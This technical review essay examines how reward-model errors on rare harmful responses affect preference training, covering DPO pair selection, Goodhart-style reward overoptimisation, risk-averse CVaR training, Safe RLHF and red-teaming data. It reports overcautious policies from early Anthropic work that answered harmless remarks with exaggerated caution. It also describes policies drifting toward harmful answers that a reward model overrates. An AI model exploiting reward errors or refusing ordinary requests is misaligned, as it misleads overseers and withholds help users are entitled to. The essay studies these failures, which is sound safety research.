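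Another experiment separated the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the quality gap between the two responses. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by changing only the rejected response added 0.8 to 1.4 points. When the rejected responses were fresh samples from the policy itself, DPO did little better than imitating the chosen responses (37.6% against 35.8%).

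Other work suggests that the rejected response matters more. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares 21 datasets and finds that the quality gap within pairs strongly predicts how much DPO improves a model, up to a threshold beyond which a wider gap adds nothing. DPO helped even when the chosen responses came from models no stronger than the one being trained. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Pan and colleagues that the chosen responses limit how well the model can perform. But both studies find that making an already poor rejected response worse brings little or no benefit.

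*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common practice of pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one can do harm when many samples are drawn. The researchers expected more samples per prompt to help, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 45.2% with five samples to 42.0% with 400.

They then drew 200 samples per prompt and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, which gave 84 policies. The best results generally came from rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean. When the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one, the Llama model had a win rate of 48.1% with this rejected response and 43.1% with the lowest-scoring one. With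 400 samples per prompt, the figures were 49.1% and 42.0%.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, perhaps because the two are so easy to tell apart that the policy learns quirks of the outliers. Their mathematical argument for this is loose because it puts the reward model's scores into DPO's loss, which contains only the policy's own implied scores. Another possible explanation is that the policy almost never gives the lowest-scoring of 400 samples, so making it rarer would not improve ordinary answers.

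They advise rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random samples and choosing the highest-scoring of as many as is practical. Developers who take few samples already avoid using the most extreme low-scoring responses as the rejected ones. For a recent family of models, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

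### What a general benchmark can miss

Pan et al. and Xiao et al. measured general quality, using AlpacaEval 2 and benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and common falsehoods. A policy that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 responses would give fewer than one, on average, across the 805 AlpacaEval questions. Eliminating those answers would raise its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the differences between training runs.

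TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, comes closest to the errors in the warfarin example. On the UltraFeedback prompts, Pan and colleagues report a score of 62.2 when the worst response was used as the rejected one and 58.6 to 59.4 when a better one was used. This suggests that a model learns something about falsehood from very bad rejected responses, but the smaller dataset in the same study shows no such pattern.

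The DPO formula also gives a different result for a rare harmful response than for the average one. Suppose such a response makes up one in 100,000 of the chosen responses. If it makes up one in 1,000 of the rejected ones, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is 0.01, and with $\beta$ at 0.5 training cuts the response to about a ten-thousandth of its former probability. If it is equally rare in both groups, the ratio is 1 and training leaves its probability roughly unchanged. Models trained on these two datasets could get the same score on AlpacaEval 2.

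Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work out what the rejected responses should look like if the chosen ones come from the reference model and the developer has a particular target policy in mind:

$$\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{target}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Responses that the developer wants to make rarer should be over-represented among the rejected ones. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 draws and the developer wants to reduce that to once in ten million. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the harmful response should make up about one in 300 of the rejected responses, some 30 times its share of the reference model's draws. The theory assumes a dataset that covers every possible response, and no real dataset does, so the figure is only a guide. Still, the result conflicts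 with any general rule that the choice of rejected response hardly matters.

Safety pairs follow this logic because, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes, the rejected response can contain the harmful content. If a slightly clumsy refusal replaced that response, the pair would no longer teach the model to avoid the harmful content.

The advice from Xiao and colleagues gives a better general assistant, but it also discards nearly all the rare harmful responses that heavy sampling finds. If a harmful response turns up once in 10,000 draws and the reward model correctly scores it lowest, rejecting the worst of 200 samples for each prompt would put about 200 harmful responses into a dataset of 10,000 prompts. Rejecting the worst of five would put in about five. A developer could follow the advice for ordinary pairs and keep the harmful responses for separate safety pairs, but neither study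 tried this.

### A bad response with a top score

In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the score is a function of true quality, so equally bad responses must get equal scores. The theorem therefore can't represent a reward model that scores most dangerous answers about warfarin low and a few polished ones as excellent. In the simulations that put the worst responses in the wrong order, those responses all still score below the rest. Reward model 1 made this kind of error when it ranked D above C but scored both far below the acceptable answers. Those simulations don't include the error of reward model 2, which scored D almost as high as the harmless refusal.

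Yet the exponential weight in their formula depends on the reward model's score, regardless of the response's true quality. A bad response scored near 1 gets the same boost as an excellent one. Errors in the high-reward region therefore include overrated bad responses, which a developer would miss if they tried to fix that region by comparing only excellent responses.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 draws, the scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A response this rare barely affects the spread, so training multiplies its probability by about $10\,e^{10u}/(e^{10}-1)$, where $u$ is its score.

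| Score of the harmful response | Its probability after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (the bottom) | 5 in 100 million |
| 0.5 | 7 in a million |
| 0.77 | 1 in 10,000 (unchanged) |
| 0.9 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 1 (the top) | 1 in 1,000 |

The final probability of this one response changes by a factor of about 22,000 depending on how the reward model scores it. Training makes the response more common if its score is above about 0.77, even if the best answers score higher.

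In a million responses to such prompts, the reference model would produce about 100 harmful ones. The trained policy would produce about 1,000 if the reward model ranked the harmful response highest, and probably none if it ranked that response lowest.

The difference barely affects the average win rate. A response that makes up one in 1,000 of the output can lower the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however much damage it does, because at worst it loses every comparison. Reversing the order of the top tenth of responses lowers the win rate by more than ten times as much, even though the policy still gives excellent answers.

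The answer changes if harm counts in proportion to its size. In this example, training raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, and raises the probability of the harmful response by 9 in 10,000. The added harm cancels the gain if one harmful response is about 440 times as bad as giving the worst ordinary answer instead of the best. Recommending a dangerous dose of ibuprofen may be that bad, unlike writing a clumsy limerick. Some training objectives target the worst outcomes directly, and they require far more accuracy about the worst responses than an objective based on the average does.

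The KL penalty offers little protection. Making the harmful response ten times as common adds only about 0.0014 to the KL divergence, out of a total of 1.3, because the penalty averages over all the policy's responses and this one is still rare.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove an extreme version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the score as true utility plus an error, and consider errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are rare but not exponentially rare. To add 10 to the average score, responses that score above 1,000 would need to make up only 1% of the output, and responses above a million only a thousandth of a percent. The higher the scores, the less probability has to move, and with a heavy tail the KL divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero. So some policies have an enormous average score yet stay very close to the reference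 model and are no more useful than it.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the KL penalty raises utility without limit, provided that utility itself has no upper bound. They had the reward model Starling 7B score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model and found a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes widely used open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and creates heavy tails artificially to study their effects. Limiting scores to a fixed range rules out the extreme case, which is why no response in the worked example can become more than about ten times as common.

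This makes the total collapse that the theorem describes fairly unlikely with current reward models. It is much weaker evidence about individual harmful responses. A sample of 16,000 would probably not include a response that appears once in 100,000 draws, and light-tailed errors can still rank such a response near the top. The reassuring theorem also doesn't quite apply, because it requires errors that are independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues note that real errors don't seem to be.

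### Will annotators see the overrated responses?

Training and best-of-n selection both make an overrated response more common, so developers who collect new comparisons will see it and can correct its score.

Anthropic's iterated online training in 2022 worked this way. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive, and Zhang and colleagues call it the standard remedy, though slow and costly.

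The table shows how many labels it would take to correct the reward model's score in the worked example, where it ranks the harmful response highest. In each comparison, an annotator sees two responses. The number of examples needed to correct the score depends on how well the reward model generalizes, and the last column assumes 100.

| Source of the responses | Harmful share | Comparisons for a 95% chance of seeing one | Comparisons to collect 100 |
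|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 500,000 |
| Trained policy | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Best of 16 from the reference model | 1 in 625 | 940 | 31,000 |
| Best of 16 from the trained policy | 1 in 63 | 94 | 3,100 |

These numbers are manageable. Anthropic's second batch in 2022 contained 52,000 helpfulness comparisons, mostly from best-of-16 selection. That would have been enough to show annotators more than 100 examples of such a response. The reply is convincing for errors that affect every prompt, such as a general preference for flattery.

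It is weaker for errors confined to particular subjects. If only one prompt in 1,000 asks about combining medicines, and the harmful answer appears only there, all the numbers in the table grow a thousandfold. Even best-of-16 selection from the trained policy would then require about 94,000 comparisons for a 95% chance of at least one example. A developer can avoid most of these comparisons by deliberately collecting prompts about medicines, but must first suspect the problem.

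The annotator must also notice the harm. If annotators recognize it only a quarter of the time, the developer needs four times as many comparisons to collect 100 correct verdicts, and the mistaken verdicts move the score in the wrong direction. Such mistakes are likely, because the reward model probably learned from annotators to score long, confident answers highly.

Experiments on repeated rounds of training can avoid this difficulty by using simulated annotators. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, uses labels from a much larger reward model and treats them as true human preference. This makes many rounds cheap to study, but because the simulated annotator is right by definition, the experiments can't show how often real annotators would notice that a well-written response is false.

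### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The formula for the best policy describes the result of training to completion. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyzes how the policy changes during policy gradient training, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that developers commonly use. It sorts reward errors by whether they slow, speed up or barely affect the rise in true reward.

In the simplest version of the analysis, each response has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and responses share no features. The logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

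$$\pi(y)\,\bigl[\,r(y) - \bar{r}\,\bigr]$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's current average score. A response gains ground if its score is above average, but the push on it is proportional to its present probability. A response with probability one in 10,000 gets a push 5,000 times weaker than one with probability one half and the same score.

Four kinds of error follow from this that bear on bad responses.

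| Error | Effect on the rise in true reward |
|---|---|
| A poor response scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may move towards it |
| A poor response that is more likely than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may stall near it |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless: the response does not gain probability |
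| A very improbable response gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time: the policy hardly changes |

Errors can also help when they give a mediocre response too low a score. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy was initially much more likely to give the mediocre response than the best one. Trained with the correct rewards, it came to give mostly the mediocre response and took a long time to switch to the best one. When the researchers scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy learned to give the best response without this delay. They prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

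For the warfarin question, the mediocre response might be B, the refusal. Scoring B too low could push the policy towards A, the useful warning, but only if the reward model also scores C and D low. Otherwise, the policy could learn to give C or D instead of refusing.

The classification supports Zhang and colleagues on misordered bad responses. Under reward model 1, C and D both score far below average, so confusing them is harmless. More surprisingly, the classification would normally also count reward model 2's error as harmless if the policy starts out giving A and B equally often and C and D only rarely. The average score is then about 1.6, and D's inflated score of 1.1 falls below it.

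An error that doesn't slow the rise in average true reward can still leave a dangerous response much more common. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the best policy under reward model 1 gives D about 1/1,800 as often as the reference model did, while the best policy under reward model 2 gives it about a quarter as often. D is therefore almost 500 times as common under reward model 2 as under reward model 1.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that training on the flawed scores and training on the true ones yield nearly the same policy if the scores differ only on responses that are rare enough at the start of training. The paper measures similarity by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. Raising the probability of a harmful response from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 changes that distance by only 0.0009, so two policies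 can be nearly identical by this measure even though one gives the harmful response ten times as often.

The guarantee also holds only for a limited training time, because the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. In one simple case, each extra unit of time cuts that probability by a factor of about 22,000. Still, the analysis shows that the tenfold rise in the worked example is where training ends up, and that a short run may stop well before it. Shared features, however, can raise the probability of D even if the policy never samples it. For example, if the reward model favors long, confident answers in general, training on common ones can have this effect.

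*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* also turns the classification into a revised measure of accuracy. The revised measure overlooks a misranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt:

$$\text{correct if} \quad \max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{\,r(y^+),\ \bar{r}\,\}$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen response and the $y_k^-$ are the rejected ones. The researchers trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The revised measure was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to examples with improbable responses did not consistently help, so errors on those responses are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts so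 poorly.

The revised measure suits a developer who wants the highest average quality, but it could mislead one who worries about rare harm. For example, if a reward model scored D at 1.3 and the refusal at 1.2, and the policy's average was 1.6, the measure would count that comparison as correct.

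## Which uses of a reward model need accuracy on bad responses?

A reward model needs accurate scores for bad responses if a developer uses it to improve the worst responses directly, limit the harm they do, block them, or penalize serious ones more heavily than trivial ones. Training for the highest average reward can work even if the model ranks bad responses in the wrong order, because the training makes all of them rare.

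### Averaging only the worst responses

Risk-averse training replaces the average score with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure common in finance. CVaR is the mean score of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid R \le q_\alpha\,]$$

Here $q_\alpha$ is the cut-off below which that worst fraction lies. Suppose ten responses score 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.5, 1.4, 1.2, 0.5, −2.0 and −3.0. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a reward model that overrates the worst response, scoring it −2.0 instead of −3.0.

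| $\alpha$ | Responses averaged | CVaR | CVaR with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | Worst five | −0.38 | −0.18 |
| 0.2 | Worst two | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| 0.1 | Worst one | −3.0 | −2.0 |

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) expresses CVaR as a weighted average in which the weights average one but a single outcome can have a weight of up to $1/\alpha$. An error in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses can therefore count $1/\alpha$ times as much in CVaR as in the mean. At $\alpha = 0.1$, an error of 1.0 on the worst 10% of responses shifts the mean by 0.1 and CVaR by 1.0.

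Misordering among bad responses matters more when policies are compared on CVaR, which at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the average score of the worst 10% of responses. Two policies might both answer the warfarin question with A 90% of the time. The rest of the time, one gives C, the milder error, and the other gives D, the maximum dose for a week. Reward model 1 scores C at −2.5 and D at −2.0, so it wrongly ranks the second policy higher. The second policy's lead is 0.5 on CVaR but only 0.05 on average score, which a slight difference in the ordinary responses could outweigh.

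Overrating a bad response causes a different problem when training updates only on the worst fifth of responses. If the reward model scored the worst of the ten responses at 1.3 instead of −3.0, that response would no longer be among the worst two, so training would leave it out.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning, step by step

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR to language models, mostly GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The model had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, or continue internet comments without being toxic, even when the opening was hostile. They used existing sentiment and toxicity classifiers as reward models.

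The researchers first fine-tuned the model on positive or non-toxic text. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model completed 128 prompts and the classifier scored the completions. For the first 30 rounds, the model learned from all 128, because a model trained only on failures has little chance to learn what success looks like. After that, the researchers steadily discarded more of the highest-scoring completions. For movie reviews, training lasted 194 rounds, and the share kept fell to 70% about halfway through the reduction and to 40% near the end. For toxic comments, it fell to 20%. The researchers applied the usual KL penalty throughout.

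The tests used the prompts with the most negative openings. On movie reviews, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original GPT-2, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The last two scores varied considerably across the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The gains on toxicity were smaller but more consistent. The text became slightly less fluent by one measure.

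These results are more about difficult prompts than rare responses. Each prompt in a batch had one completion, so the "worst" completions were largely those with the worst openings. The movie-review run produced about 25,000 completions, so a response that appears once in 10,000 draws would have turned up only two or three times.

The method relies on a scorer that can identify the worst completions. Chaudhary and colleagues used the same classifiers to train the models and to grade them, and report no separate test of how well the classifiers rank the worst text. The toxicity classifier is very good at separating toxic comments from harmless ones, but ranking the worst text is harder. In one of their sentiment examples, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues it after the words "The acting" with "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier gave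 this continuation a good score despite the abrupt reversal.

### How small should the worst fraction be?

A simple example from Ni and Lai shows how the choice of $\alpha$ affects rare harms. Suppose a response is worth 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. If $p$ is no larger than $\alpha$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = 1 - \frac{p}{\alpha}$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, CVaR is 0.9995 at $\alpha = 0.2$, 0.9 at $\alpha = 0.001$ and 0 at $\alpha = 0.0001$. A developer who averages the worst fifth of responses will hardly notice this harm unless its score is extremely low. A much smaller $\alpha$ makes the harm visible, but it also increases the effect of scoring errors and requires more samples. At $\alpha = 0.001$, a sample of a thousand responses contains, on average, one from the worst 0.1%.

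No single level $\alpha$ suits every use, so Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input. A developer can then make the policy more cautious without retraining it. Their objective applies CVaR to the responses to each prompt separately, which is closer to the problem of a rare bad answer to an ordinary question.

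They use an equivalent definition of CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\max(\eta - R,\,0)]\right\}$$

In the example with ten scores, setting $\eta$ to −2.0 leaves one response below it, by one point. The average shortfall across the ten is 0.1, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.5. Subtracting this from $\eta$ gives a CVaR of −2.5, as before. During training, a small network learns the best $\eta$ for each prompt and risk level while the policy learns to raise the result. The policy contains several sets of extra parameters, and another small network computes how to mix them for a given $\alpha$.

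The main experiments used a tiny model, Pythia-70M, and others used models of up to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained the policy at five risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. The table shows results on a task of avoiding harmful answers. Each figure is the mean safety score of the worst fraction of responses, and higher is safer.

| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
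|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse fine-tuning at $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse fine-tuning at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse fine-tuning at the level tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One policy for all levels | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable policy nearly matched policies trained for each level. Training at $\alpha = 0.9$, which is close to ordinary average-reward training, gave much lower scores on the worst fifth. The policy trained at 0.1 also did better on the worst 80%, so caution did not visibly hurt performance on this task. On movie reviews, however, the policy trained at 0.1 scored lower on the worst 80%, at 0.79 compared with 0.89 for the one trained at 0.9.

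As in the earlier work, Liu and colleagues graded the results with the same scorers they used in training. As a check, they had a different language model rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10, and its ratings largely agreed with the scorers' about which policies were better. But they report this check as how often one policy's response beats another's, which gives little information about how bad the worst responses are. They suggest that future work have people score several responses to each prompt and average the lowest scores. They offer no rule for choosing $\alpha$, but note that studies in the energy industry often use values from 0.01 to 0.1.

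### Wrong labels and the worst fraction

Ni and Lai analyze what happens to risk-averse training when some preference labels are wrong. In each of $K$ rounds, a policy produces one outcome and an annotator compares it with a fixed reference. An adversary may then flip the annotator's answer, up to $C$ times in all. The researchers measure the total shortfall in CVaR compared with always using the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, their method keeps the shortfall below a multiple of

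$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha}$$

where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score gaps into choice probabilities. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy labels, and the second is the cost of the flipped ones. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100. This is an upper limit and real losses may be smaller, but it suggests that a developer who focuses on the worst 1% of outcomes should worry more about wrong labels than about having too few.

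The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so we can infer the value of bad outcomes from comparisons of ordinary ones. Both terms also grow as $\kappa$ shrinks, and $\kappa$ shrinks when score gaps are wide, so very bad outcomes are hard to learn about even when no labels are flipped.

The method limits the damage from flipped labels by giving less weight to comparisons with unusual features. This roughly halved the total shortfall in simulations that used no language model and had nine possible policies, 20 flipped labels in 6,000 rounds and $\alpha$ at 0.2. But comparisons that involve rare bad responses are likely to have unusual features, so the method could also give less weight to some of the few unflipped labels for the worst responses.

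### Limiting average harm

A developer can also keep the usual goal of high average reward and add a limit on harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a well-known method of this kind. One model, the reward model, learns from annotators which responses are more helpful. A second, the cost model, learns which are more harmful. Training then maximizes helpfulness, with the usual KL penalty, subject to a limit on average cost:

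$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x,y)\,] \le \tau$$

Annotators also label each response as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the resulting loss for a pair:

$$-\log\sigma(c_{\text{worse}} - c_{\text{better}}) - \log\sigma(s_{\text{worse}}\,c_{\text{worse}}) - \log\sigma(s_{\text{better}}\,c_{\text{better}})$$

Here "worse" means more harmful, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so that zero separates safe from unsafe. Both responses in a pair can be unsafe, and such pairs train the cost model to rank harmful responses against each other.

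During training, a multiplier sets how heavily cost counts against helpfulness. The multiplier rises while a moving average of recent costs is above the limit and falls while the average is below the limit. The developers ran three rounds of fine-tuning.

An average limit can permit rare disasters because harmless responses offset harmful ones. Suppose the limit is zero and a policy's responses cost −1, except for one in 1,000, which costs 500. The average is about −0.5, so the policy passes. Another policy whose every response costs 0.1, just over the line into unsafe, fails. CVaR would rank the two the other way round. (For costs, the worst fraction is the highest, and the first policy's worst 1% averages 49.)

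The cost model probably wouldn't assign a cost of 500 anyway. Its pairwise loss flattens out at wide gaps, and the safety labels have only two values, so it may score a catastrophe at 8. The average cost is then −0.99, almost the same as without the catastrophe. For a limit on average cost to prevent rare disasters, the cost model's scores would have to reflect how bad they are, which neither the comparisons nor the labels record.

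*BeaverTails* (2023) shows that applying Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, shifted the whole distribution of costs lower on prompts meant to provoke harm. A fixed cost model produced these measurements, so they can't reveal harmful responses to which that model assigns too low a cost.

One later method, described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), requires high statistical confidence that the policy is within the limit. This guards against being misled by an unlucky sample, but if the guarantee still concerns average harm, harmless responses can offset a disastrous one.

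### Limiting the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new policy's costs with those of a reference policy at every quantile. First-order stochastic dominance holds if the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference's at the median, the 99th percentile and every other quantile. This rules out accepting a rare disaster in exchange for many small improvements.

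Exact dominance is hard to train for, so the researchers require a minimum total improvement instead:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\bigr)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Here $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, and $\kappa$ is now the required improvement. A developer can use the weights $w(q)$ to emphasize part of the distribution. Putting all the weight on the highest costs targets CVaR.

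The formula counts the quantiles where the new policy improves and ignores those where it gets worse. Suppose the reference policy's cost is always 0 and the required improvement is 10. With equal weights, a policy whose cost is −11 on 99.9% of responses and 500 on the rest meets the requirement, because its total improvement is 10.99. The proof that the method reduces risk therefore applies fully only if no quantile gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues say that the amount by which quantiles get worse typically approaches zero as training proceeds. Weighting only the worst 0.1% of responses would rule out this policy, provided that the cost model had assigned those responses high costs.

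In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained with seven weightings of costs and compared with Safe RLHF. With CVaR weights, 97% of responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the model before reinforcement learning. With equal weights, 92% were safe, so the advantage over Safe RLHF seems to come from emphasizing high costs, not from comparing distributions alone. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but lower costs in the tail, and the reward model rated its responses as less helpful.

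These safety judgements came from the cost model used in training. As an outside check, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini compare responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training. The CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, with the rest tied. That difference is well within the variation between training runs. Two of the other versions that emphasize high costs did somewhat better, at 28% against 20% and 30% against 21%. These comparisons support a modest benefit at most, and they don't test whether the cost model ranks the most harmful responses correctly.

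### Blocking responses below a score

Developers can also use a reward model as a filter that blocks any response scoring below a threshold. The filter doesn't have to rank the responses it blocks, but the threshold has to mark where acceptable responses begin, and comparisons alone don't determine that point.

Rho and Lee let their annotators reject every response, which sets a separate threshold for each prompt. Their model assumes that the odds of choosing a given response over rejecting everything don't depend on the other responses. Near-copies break this assumption. If an annotator would reject one bad response 88% of the time, the model predicts that adding a near-copy lowers the rejection rate to 79%, although the copy gives the annotator no new reason to accept either. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable for comparisons within one prompt but recommend a richer model when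 the responses are closely related.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use human ratings to set the threshold. They point out that the same toxicity score of 0.85 might be unacceptable at work but acceptable in historical research. In their procedure, the model writes several responses to each prompt in a sample, and people rate the harm in every response. For each prompt and every possible threshold, the researchers keep the responses with machine scores below the threshold and record the worst human rating among them. If no response passes, the model declines to answer, and the rating is zero.

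They then calculate the CVaR of these ratings across prompts and add a margin for sampling error. They choose the most permissive threshold for which this total stays within the developer's limit, both at that threshold and at every stricter one. In use, the model writes several responses, discards those that fail the threshold and returns any that remain. With enough rated prompts, the harm stays within the limit at the chosen level of confidence, whichever response the model returns.

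The guarantee holds even if the machine's scores bear no relation to the human ratings. A poor scorer makes the system decline more often instead of letting more harm through. This is the only method in this section that includes a human check of the scorer on bad responses. The check can still miss rare disasters, because if one prompt in 10,000 leads to one, 1,000 rated prompts will include no such case about 90% of the time. The rated prompts must also resemble those that users will send. Chen and colleagues allow a developer to replace the human ratings with scores from a Bradley-Terry model, but that would bring back the problem of the missing zero point.

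### Penalties that depend on severity

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used graded penalties for harm in training GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its earlier models mainly to decide whether to answer or refuse a request. That worked poorly for requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, because a small change of wording could turn a refusal into a full answer. In safe-completion training, OpenAI evaluates the response instead of the request.

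One reward model scores safety $s$ from 0 to 1, and another scores helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response that follows OpenAI's safety policy gets an $s$ of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a mild or borderline violation gets a value in between. A refusal can get a high $h$ if it includes a reason and a useful alternative.

Suppose such a refusal has an $h$ of 0.6 and an $s$ of 1, so its reward is 0.6. A detailed but dangerous answer has an $h$ of 0.9. If the safety model gives the dangerous answer an $s$ of 0, the answer's reward is 0. If the safety model wrongly scores it as borderline, at 0.7, the answer's reward is 0.63, which is higher than the refusal's. Because $h$ multiplies $s$, a safety error changes the reward most for responses that look most helpful. The method therefore needs examples of violations at different levels of severity,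 especially polished ones. It doesn't need to rank severe violations against each other, because they should all get a reward near zero.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Thinking and o3, an earlier model trained on refusals, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on prompts of unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. A reasoning model then rated the severity of the remaining failures without seeing OpenAI's policy. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

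GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained two otherwise similar models, one with each method, and found the same shift towards milder failures. The safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests, although its extra failures were probably less severe.

Human reviewers checked part of this by comparing responses to 2,000 prompts, with three to five reviewers per prompt. They rated the safety of each response on a four-point scale, using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. The share of responses with the lowest rating, "unsafe", was 33% lower for the safe-completion model in the controlled comparison and 50% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. Their ratings are much better evidence about bad responses than ratings by the scorer used in training. But the reviewers judged the finished models, not the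 safety scores used to train them, and their lowest rating covered everything from a clearly harmful tip to a potential catastrophe.

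## What happens when people are asked to find and label bad responses?

Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful responses, is the obvious way to collect those that ordinary sampling misses. Anthropic used it on a large scale for its 2022 assistant. Workers found many harmful responses, and models trained on their choices became much harder to provoke. But many early versions also responded to harmless remarks with exaggerated caution.

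### Conversations that went downhill

Anthropic's red-team workers picked the more harmful of two responses at each turn. That response then became part of the conversation, which typically included about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues chose this rule so that workers could trick and exploit the model as fully as possible, which suited the researchers' other work on harmful behavior.

Asking workers to pick the more harmful response in a pair produces the same label as asking for the less harmful one, but it changes later pairs because the chosen response becomes part of the conversation. Suppose each response has a 20% chance of being harmful, whatever came before. A worker who picks the more harmful response adds a harmful one to the conversation 36% of the time, compared with 4% for a worker who picks the less harmful response. By the fourth comparison, the conversation already contains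 a harmful response in 74% of cases under the first rule and 12% under the second. The gap is wider if one harmful answer makes another more likely.

Many of the later comparisons therefore probably came from conversations in which the model had already given in to the user. They help show which bad responses are worse, but provide little evidence of what the model should have done instead. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, but their data contained few examples of this.

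The effect appeared during reinforcement learning, when the researchers scored the policy on held-out prompts. Its scores stayed within the usual range of the comparison data on helpfulness prompts, but on red-team prompts they rose into the upper tail of the red-team data, where the reward model had few training examples. Many of these policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

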